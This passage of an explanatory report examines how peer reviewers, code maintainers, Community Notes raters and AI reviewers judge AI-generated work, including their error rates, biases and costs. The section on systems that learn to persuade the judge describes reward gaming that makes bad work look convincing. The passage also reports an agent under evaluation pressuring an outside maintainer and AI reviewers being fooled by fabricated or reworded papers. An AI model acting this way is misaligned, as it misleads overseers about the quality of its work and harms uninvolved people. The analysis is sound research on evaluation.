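One acceptance in three submissions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true acceptance rate. The result also doesn't show that the AI's papers were worse than the workshop's usual submissions. If each of three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted 22% of the time.

Even this wide range applies only to manuscripts that people had selected. As with Repairnator's patches, the success rate would be lower if it counted every attempt, but the team does not give the total number of manuscripts. *The AI Scientist-v2* states that the aim was to see whether at least one paper could pass, not to measure how often papers pass.

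### Later acceptances and the people behind them

Other companies reported acceptances soon afterwards. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* (Buntz, 2025) reports the company's claim that ICLR 2025 workshops accepted three of the four papers it submitted from Carl. Three acceptances out of four are compatible with a true acceptance rate of anywhere from 19% to 99%.

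Zochi, a system from the company Intology, is a stronger case because the main conference of ACL 2025 accepted its paper on a security weakness of language models. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700, about a fifth, for the main conference. According to Intology's announcement, reproduced in the post *zochi publishes a paper*, the paper's final review score was in the top 8.2% of submissions.

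Intology says Zochi passed peer review "independently", which is an overstatement. People chose the research area, made the figures, formatted the citations, fixed writing errors, and checked all the results and code. They also wrote the replies to the reviewers. Intology submitted only this paper because it thought this one deserved publication, so the acceptance is weak evidence of the quality of Zochi's typical output.

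In 2026, the artificial life conference ALIFE accepted a paper as a main-conference talk after its human authors had used a system called The Agentic Scientist for parts of the research. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) stresses that people produced the paper using the system as a tool, and thoroughly verified and edited the manuscript before submitting it. The acceptance is evidence that the system can contribute to publishable work, but not that it could have written the paper alone.

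Hsu, in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, credits GPT-5 with the main idea of a paper that *Physics Letters B* accepted after peer review. Hsu, a human author, used some AI models to generate steps of the research and others to verify them. The idea was a test of whether nonlinear versions of quantum theory are consistent with relativity. But Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, found that the test measures a different property and can't detect whether a theory is nonlinear. Physicists had identified a correct test 35 years earlier. If Oppenheim is right, both the AI verifiers and the journal's reviewers missed a basic error in the paper's central idea.

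These cases can't be combined into a success rate, because companies have good reason to announce acceptances and little reason to announce rejections, and nobody knows how many AI-written papers committees have turned down. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, concludes that fully automated systems have not yet consistently met the standards of major conferences and journals.

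Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, published its rejections as well as its acceptances. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that every paper had to have an AI system as its main author. The organisers accepted 48 of the 253 complete submissions. In 23.3% of submissions, the human co-authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage, but such papers made up only 14.9% of those accepted. The organisers therefore accepted about 7 of these 59 papers (12%), compared with about 21% of the rest. The difference suggests that human involvement helped, but with numbers this small it could be chance.

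### When two committees judge the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees to measure how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. The table gives the results from Cortes and Lawrence for 2014 and from Beygelzimer and colleagues for 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
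| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with a disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

Another committee would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of submissions. The real committees disagreed about a third less often, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.35. This is close to the kappa for the Remote Labor Index's evaluators when they compared two agents' work.

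The 2021 disagreement rate may be slightly too low or too high. It counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%. But some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee had given the better scores, which could have made the two committees disagree more often.

Most disagreements were not about outright errors. The 2021 organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody found a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four papers for that reason. They also asked the chairs of papers with split decisions what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said the paper was borderline. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

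Committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Being selected among the top few percent is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it sounds.

### What one decision is worth, and what many are worth

In 2021, a paper had about a 23% chance of acceptance before anyone had reviewed it. The chance that one committee would accept it was 49% if the other had accepted it and 15% if the other had rejected it. A single acceptance is therefore evidence that other experts would approve of a paper, but it raises the chance only to about half.

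These experiments measure reliability, and they can't show how many decisions were right. Two quite different situations would both produce the 2021 results, assuming that the committees decided independently and that papers are simply good or bad:

| | If committees never accept bad papers | If the share of good papers equals the share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers among submissions | 46% | 23% |
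| Chance that a committee accepts a good paper | 49% | 68% |
| Chance that a committee accepts a bad paper | 0% | 9% |
| Good papers among those accepted | 100% | 68% |

Every accepted paper is good in one situation and nearly a third are bad in the other, so distinguishing the two situations requires outside evidence about the papers. The 68% here follows from an assumption about how many papers are good, and it matches the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted golden patches only by coincidence.

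Cortes and Lawrence point out that "consistency does not imply correctness." Committees that accepted the papers with the most references, for example, would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but real correlation among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced (0.22). They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

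Citations are a rough measure of quality, since they also reflect fashion and publicity. The accepted papers had all scored fairly well, and such a narrow range of scores makes any correlation with citations harder to detect. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Averages over many papers are much more informative than single decisions, because random errors tend to cancel out. If two AI systems each submitted 100 papers and committees accepted 20 from one and 32 from the other, the gap would be just about too large to attribute to chance. Estimating a single system's acceptance rate to within ten percentage points takes around 80 submissions. Sakana AI's team submitted three papers, partly to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

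Reviewer errors that consistently favor a system do not cancel out, however many papers it submits. If reviewers consistently overrate fluent writing, or can't see faults in the code, the acceptance rate will be too high for a system that writes fluently and codes badly. Repeated attempts create a similar problem when only the successes become public. If each bad paper has a 9% chance of acceptance, somebody who submits ten of them has about a 60% chance of getting at least one accepted.

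### Detecting flawed papers

Reading a paper seems to be a poor way to find hidden faults in automated research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test by Luo and colleagues in which half the papers had such faults. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Audits that also used records of how the system had done the work were right 81.5% of the time. Similarly, the most serious error in The AI Scientist's workshop paper was visible only in the code.

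AI reviewers can also be easy to fool. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2025) found that 2025 models acting as reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers with fabricated results, often after raising concerns about their integrity. The models detected fabrication barely better than chance. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on human reviewers, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

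Lu and colleagues built an AI reviewer and compared its verdicts with ICLR's decisions. They argue that it is about as accurate as human reviewers, using the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees as the human standard. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66%, the same as the human figure.

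| | Accepts papers the conference accepted | Accepts papers the conference rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 48% | 17% |
| AI reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 83% | 52% |

Although the averages are equal, they result from opposite tendencies. The AI reviewer agreed with most of the conference's acceptances, but it would also have accepted over half of the papers the conference rejected. Its approval of an AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence that a committee would accept the paper.

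The same caution applies to *ScientistTwo* (2026), which reports that its system's papers scored higher on average than papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026. Two AI reviewers gave the scores, and no conference committee was involved. Scores can depend heavily on the choice of AI reviewer. At Agents4Science, three models scored the same submissions on a scale of 1 to 6 with the same instructions, and GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30 while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. On the papers that a human expert also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 on average, and Gemini's by 2.73.

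An editor can also question the authors. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, chose ten papers he was about to reject and invited their authors to discuss them. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that authors came for seven of the papers, and that for three of those they could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant. Shah rejected all ten. Because he chose only papers already heading for rejection, this doesn't show how common such authors are, but it does show that a paper can reach an editor without its authors understanding it.

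### Community Notes on X

The social network X makes a different kind of editorial decision, and makes far more of them. Its users write Community Notes, which are short corrections or additions to other people's posts. X shows a note publicly only if enough raters find it helpful, including raters who have usually disagreed with each other in the past. AI systems can now write notes too, but people still rate the notes.

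*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test of one AI note writer. Most notes, whoever wrote them, never got a clear verdict.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| No clear verdict | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Rated helpful, out of notes with a verdict | 92% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when all notes were counted, but worse when only notes with a clear verdict were. A note may lack a verdict because raters disagreed or because too few people rated it. Counting open pull requests similarly reversed the ranking of Copilot and Devin. The AI had a higher share of helpful notes than 84.7% of individual human writers but fell below the human average, presumably because a minority of prolific and successful writers raises that average.

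The rule about disagreement makes it harder for one political camp to push through a note that only its members like. But a true note that one camp dislikes can also stay hidden, so the rule probably reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Agreement between opponents also doesn't prove that a note is accurate, since both sides can believe the same mistake.

AI writers have since become a large part of the system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits them with 86.0% growth in the number of helpful notes shown on X. Most of their successful notes were on posts where no person had proposed a note. A simple comparison of AI and human acceptance rates would miss this benefit and would also compare notes on different kinds of posts.

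Since February 2026, raters have also helped write some of the notes they judge. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X's model Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions from contributors. Raters who approve such a note are partly approving their own changes, much like a maintainer who merges a pull request that an agent revised at their request.

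## Bias, inconsistency and cost compared

The judges in these studies range from a single pytest maintainer to the thousands of volunteers who review for a NeurIPS conference. They differ in what they know about a piece of work, what they risk by accepting it and how long they spend on it. In the table, a judge is blind if they aren't told whether a person or an AI did the work.

| Case | Who judges | Live or hypothetical | Blind | What researchers know about errors | Cost of one judgment |
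|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's SWE-bench study | Four maintainers | Hypothetical | Yes | Reviewers turned down 32% of golden patches; no figure for false acceptances | Hourly pay and a bonus |
| Agent pull requests in AIDev | Often the developer who ran the agent | Live | Usually not | Nothing | None for researchers; maintainers' time |
| Speed fixes (Qi and colleagues) | Maintainers, or the developer who ran the agent | Live | Usually not | 12 of 30 merges and 6 of 23 rejections were false | As above, plus 72 timed runs to check a merged fix |
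| FrontierCode | Maintainers, through a rubric | Hypothetical | Yes, as the rubric comes first | No published check against new reviews | Over 40 hours per task, then very little per patch |
| Remote Labor Index | Three trained evaluators | Hypothetical | No | No mistakes in 50 rechecked comparisons | 11.4 minutes |
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | Hypothetical | Yes | Experts agree 71% of the time | Over an hour |
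| NeurIPS 2021 | Committees of researchers | Live | Authors' names hidden | A second committee rejected 51% of the first one's acceptances | At least three volunteer reviews |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | An AI reviewer | Hypothetical | All patches were AI work | It accepted 47% of wrong patches and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones | About nine cents |

None of these cases combines a live decision, a blind judge and measured error rates in both directions. Researchers who run the review themselves can hide the author from the judge, but the accepted work doesn't go into use. Maintainers making live decisions usually know or can guess who sent the work. NeurIPS decisions are live and reviewers don't see the authors' names, but nobody can check whether a paper deserved acceptance.

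The most reliable error rates come from the speed fixes and from Opus's reviews of Django patches, because the code could be rerun. For GDPval and NeurIPS, researchers know only how often judges agree.

The error figures also have different denominators. The 12 false merges are 40% of the speed fixes that maintainers merged, whereas Opus's 47% is a share of all the wrong patches it judged. As a share of the patches it accepted, Opus's errors would be only about 9% for a typical batch of Django patches.

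### Influences that belong to the decision

A maintainer has to decide whether a change suits the project and whether anyone will look after it. Tests can't determine either, so both are part of what acceptance is supposed to measure.

Farrag measured a small part of this project knowledge by searching 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing items outside the proposed change, such as functions and files. About 6.5% of the comments contained one, though the true share is probably higher because the search missed many references. In one case, an agent edited the documentation of the Phoenix project, and a reviewer pointed to a function in another file as the more common choice for evaluating data in batches. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high in a project with ten times as many code files. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' pull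 requests and people's, so these comments appear to be a normal part of review rather than a special hurdle for AI.

Acceptance also depends on whether someone is willing to maintain the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports how 239 people with code review experience said they handle AI-written pull requests. Before reviewing one, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose. An agent working alone may fail the maintenance requirement however good its code is.

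The submitter's standing and a dislike of AI work shouldn't affect a decision about how good the work is. Standing can still be useful evidence to a maintainer who has no time to check a claim. Qi and colleagues found that the merge rate for speed fixes rose from about a third to 70% as an agent's record in the repository improved. There is no similar justification for considering other personal information. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Terrell and others in which acceptance patterns on GitHub differed depending on whether a contributor's gender was identifiable.

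### How reviewers react to an AI label

Survey respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a revision without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests, once for human-written code and once for AI-written code. The figures are the shares who chose "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
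| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should leave behaviour the same | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of the label, because the question about AI code always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. People's survey answers may also differ from what they do at work. The team found email addresses for nearly 3,900 developers and advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses. People with strong feelings about AI code may have been more likely to reply.

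Prejudice alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern. The drop was largest for restructured code, where passing the tests is weak evidence that the program still behaves as before. If a person wrote the change, the reviewer can often assume that somebody understood the old code. That assumption is less safe with an agent, so asking for an explanation may be a sensible response to missing information. The small drop for security code is less informative, since few respondents would accept such code without an explanation, whoever wrote it.

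### Which study designs remove which influences

Each design in this table removes some influences and leaves others in place.

| Design | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hide who did the work (METR, GDPval) | Standing and the AI label | Recognisable AI habits |
| Send AI work under a human name (Repairnator) | The AI label | The low standing of an unknown junior engineer |
| Compare one developer's requests with and without an agent (Watanabe and colleagues) | Most differences in standing and between projects | The AI label, and differences between tasks |
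| Compare requests within one repository (Qi and colleagues) | Differences in scope and strictness between projects | Standing and the AI label |
| Mix in human work that was once accepted (METR) | General strictness | Dislike of habits peculiar to AI code |
| Write the criteria in advance (FrontierCode) | Standing and the AI label | Anything the author of the criteria left out |

Hiding the author also removes legitimate information. METR's maintainers could not consider whether a patch's author would answer comments or still be around next year. This helps in measuring code quality but makes it harder to predict what would happen to a real pull request.

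Researchers could isolate the effect of the label by showing the same patches to two groups of maintainers, labelled as AI work for one group and as human work for the other. None of the studies in the table did this. If the label lowered acceptance from 86% to 74%, as the survey suggests for cleanup, a study would need about 155 independent reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

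### Inconsistent judges

Even without any bias, competent judges would still disagree, as the two NeurIPS committees often did. Getting more opinions on each piece of work can help. Suppose a reviewer accepts 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If three such reviewers vote independently, the majority accepts about 76% of the good patches and 3% of the bad ones. The benefit is smaller if the reviewers have similar tastes or tend to miss the same faults.

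Getting extra opinions on each patch is a poor use of time when the aim is to estimate an agent's average acceptance rate. If half the patches are good, one review each of 300 patches gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Three reviews each of 100 patches take the same work but give about 7.2 points. Second opinions make more sense when tasks are scarce, when somebody needs to judge a particular patch, or when the aim is to measure reviewers' inconsistency.

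That last aim is expensive. At three reviews per paper, judging 882 papers a second time took NeurIPS volunteers more than 2,600 extra reviews.

### Hours and pay per review

Three evaluators spend 11.4 minutes each on a Remote Labor Index deliverable, about 34 minutes in total, so evaluating one agent's 240 projects takes roughly 137 hours. A GDPval comparison takes over an hour, so one expert judgment on each of the 220 public tasks takes more than 220 hours. METR asked its maintainers how long each review took, but published neither an average time nor the hourly rate.

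A FrontierCode rubric takes far more time to prepare, but researchers can reuse it. If eight models attempt a task five times each, 40 hours of preparation comes to one hour per attempt, about as long as a GDPval comparison takes. Evaluating a ninth model then takes almost no maintainer time, whereas human judges need to do a full new round of reviews for every new model.

AI reviewers are cheaper still. Xu and colleagues mention that AI reviews for the 2026 AAAI conference, which had more than 23,000 submissions, were ready within a day. But low cost doesn't help if the errors are all in the same direction, and the Remote Labor Index's automated judge more than doubled the scores of newer agents.

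### The burden on maintainers

Researchers can collect merge counts with little effort because maintainers have already done the reviewing, often unpaid. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. About a quarter called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a major problem. One respondent objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

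The same pressure affects reports of security flaws. In January 2026 the cURL project, which makes a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying for such reports. Xu and colleagues note that a surge of poor AI-generated reports had taken up much of the maintainers' attention and produced few useful findings.

A researcher who sends agents' work to real projects just to see what gets merged adds to the reviewers' workload. If each request took 20 minutes to review, 1,000 requests would take them more than 330 hours. A false acceptance would also leave a fault in software that people use.

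### Consent

The developers who received Repairnator's patches had not agreed to take part in a study. Sakana AI's workshop reviewers could opt out of judging papers that might be AI-generated, and METR's maintainers had signed up for the work.

Asking reviewers for consent can change the result. Reviewers who know that some submissions come from an AI may look harder for faults in all of them. Those who volunteer may also be more interested in AI, or more tolerant of it, than those who refuse. These effects are a reason to report how many people declined, but they don't justify testing people without their consent.

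### How contribution policies change what a rejection means

Many projects now have written rules for AI contributions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 such policies, 245 from the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and the rest from other well-known projects and organisations. The rules are recent. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, eight were created in 2025 and 84 in 2026.

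Most projects with a policy allow AI-written code, but usually with conditions.

| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI use in code | 83.3% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
| Forbids AI in discussions and reviews | 27.8% |
| Forbids AI-written code | 14.9% |

Robles (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found that projects use these rules not only to control the quality of individual changes but also to protect maintainers' scarce attention, keep contributors accountable, avoid legal trouble and preserve ways for newcomers to learn. A project can be right to reject a change on those other grounds, so a rejection may not show whether the code was good.

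Some rejections happen before anyone reads the code. In the policies, Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI work, 91 of which involved closing pull requests with little or no review. The Vitest testing project closes pull requests that seem fully automated if no real person responds within three days. In a dataset of merge outcomes, such a closure could easily look like ordinary inactivity.

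Project policies can also hide successful AI contributions. Requests, a popular Python library, lets contributors use AI but requires them to remove any tag naming it as a co-author. Researchers who identify agents' work by those tags would miss a carefully checked AI contribution to Requests but could still count an unattended agent's rejected work elsewhere.

Suppose maintainers would merge 60% of an agent's requests if they reviewed them all. If 15% of those requests go to projects that now close them unread, the merge rate falls to 51% with no change in the agent's work. Outright bans are probably too rare to lower the rate that much across GitHub, since Hora and colleagues found only 42 among the 2,000 repositories and 36 additional projects and organisations. Closures without review are harder to count because they are left to maintainers' discretion. A study of code quality should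 therefore record the policy in force at the time and treat unread requests as missing decisions, not rejections.

Disclosure rules also conflict with blind live tests. In nearly half of the projects with a policy, researchers would break the rules by hiding that an AI wrote a change. To avoid this, they would need to get the project's permission in advance or use a private copy of the repository, as METR did.

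### Systems that learn to persuade the judge

If developers train a system by rewarding acceptance, it can earn more reward by doing better work or by making bad work look better. When the judge can't see a fault, fixing it earns no extra reward, but describing the work more convincingly may.

Suppose half of a system's work is good, and reviewers accept 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. They accept 55% overall. If training raises the share of good work from 50% to 60%, acceptance rises to 62%. If training instead makes the bad work more convincing, so that reviewers accept 40% of it, acceptance rises to 65% although the share of good work is still 50%. Correcting for reviewer error with the old 20% figure would overestimate that share at 64%.

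Researchers would have to remeasure the false acceptance rate after each round of training to notice this. They would also need evidence that the original judges did not have, such as hidden tests or a review by people who never saw the system's description.

Descriptions affect whether reviewers look at a change at all. In the survey, the most common reason for putting off an AI-written pull request was a vague or generic description, which 65% of respondents selected. Withholding the description would keep it from swaying judges, but they would also lose an explanation they reasonably want.

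AI judges are open to the same problem. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Baumann and others showing that superficially rewriting a paper with AI can manipulate the score an AI reviewer gives it. Agents can also do more than reword a submission. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described how an agent under evaluation had pressured a software maintainer who had no part in the test.

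### Where an automated check is the better authority

A gatekeeper's opinion matters less when a program can check directly whether the work is correct. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a program can check that every step follows logically. A human referee may overlook a gap in a long argument or trust a well-known author, but Lean's checker accepts a proof only if it is complete, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasively it is presented.

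*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the "dying percolation conjecture", a problem about connections in random networks, among the open problems that AI agents have solved, and cites a guide to the Lean version of the proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. A journal might also reject a correct proof because the result is of little interest.

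Calculations in physics can have a similar advantage. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts and used numerical answers that were hard to guess, so no LLM judge had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. At first, several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to be wrong. The experts rechecked those problems and found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, all of the disputed answers turned out to be right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

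An expert or a program that checked answers against the original solutions would have rejected correct work wherever those solutions were wrong. The numerical format made the disagreement easy to see, and redoing the calculation resolved it.

Experts who re-examine only the disagreements will miss any problem on which they and the agent made the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are unlikely when answers are hard to guess, but they are possible here because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems. Chandra and colleagues also found after the final runs that two questions didn't specify a convention, and they adjusted the answer key to allow for this.

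The score covers only calculations that somebody has already chosen and stated clearly. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are weaker at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and physicists still make those decisions better.

Even for something as simple as running time, a single measurement may be worse evidence than an experienced maintainer's reading of the code. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Mytkowicz and others in which two incidental details of a computer's setup changed running times enough to make a speed-up look like a slowdown. Repeated runs under controlled conditions are usually better evidence.

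### Combining tests with a sample of reviews

Researchers can run the tests on every task, then ask people to review a sample of the passes and a sample of the failures.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and 600 of its patches pass the tests. Reviewers look at 100 of the passing patches and accept 50. They also look at 50 of the 400 failing patches and accept two. Each acceptance rate then counts in proportion to the size of its group:

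estimated acceptance = 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 4% = 30% + 1.6% = 31.6%.

For the margin of error, the variance of each group's rate gets the square of the group's share as its weight:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.6² × 0.50 × 0.50/100 + 0.4² × 0.04 × 0.96/50) = 6.3 percentage points.

If the researchers had instead drawn 150 of the 1,000 patches at random and found the same acceptance rate, the margin would have been

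1.96 × √(0.316 × 0.684/150) = 7.4 percentage points.

A random sample would need about 210 reviews to match the mixed design's 150, so at an hour per review, the mixed design saves about 60 hours. Both formulas treat the 1,000 patches as a very large pool. Accounting for the 15% that reviewers saw would narrow the margins to 5.7 and 6.9 points.

How the reviews are split between passes and failures has little effect on the margin. The best split for these acceptance rates, about 119 passes and 31 failures, reduces it only from 6.3 to 6.1 points. Researchers won't know the rates in advance, but a rough guess is enough.

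Skipping the failures is riskier. If researchers counted every failing patch as rejected and spent all 150 reviews on passes, the margin would shrink to 4.8 points, but the 30% estimate would leave out good patches that failed. If reviewers would have accepted 10% of the failures, the estimate would be four points too low, and researchers couldn't detect the error from their data. Even with 50 failing patches reviewed, two acceptances are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so failing patches could add between 0.2 and 5.5 points to the total.

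None of these margins covers mistakes by the reviewers themselves, which need a separate correction.

The saving grows as the tests get better at predicting what reviewers will accept. The table keeps the same 600 passes, 400 failures and 150 reviews, and changes only the acceptance rates.

| Accepted among passes | Accepted among failures | Margin, mixed design | Margin, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
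| 32% | 32% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 4% | 6.3 points | 7.4 points |
| 90% | 2% | 3.9 points | 8.0 points |

Test results don't help when reviewers accept passes and failures equally often, so a random sample is just as good. When reviewers accept nearly all passes and almost no failures, the test results remove most of the uncertainty, and reviewers only have to find the exceptions.
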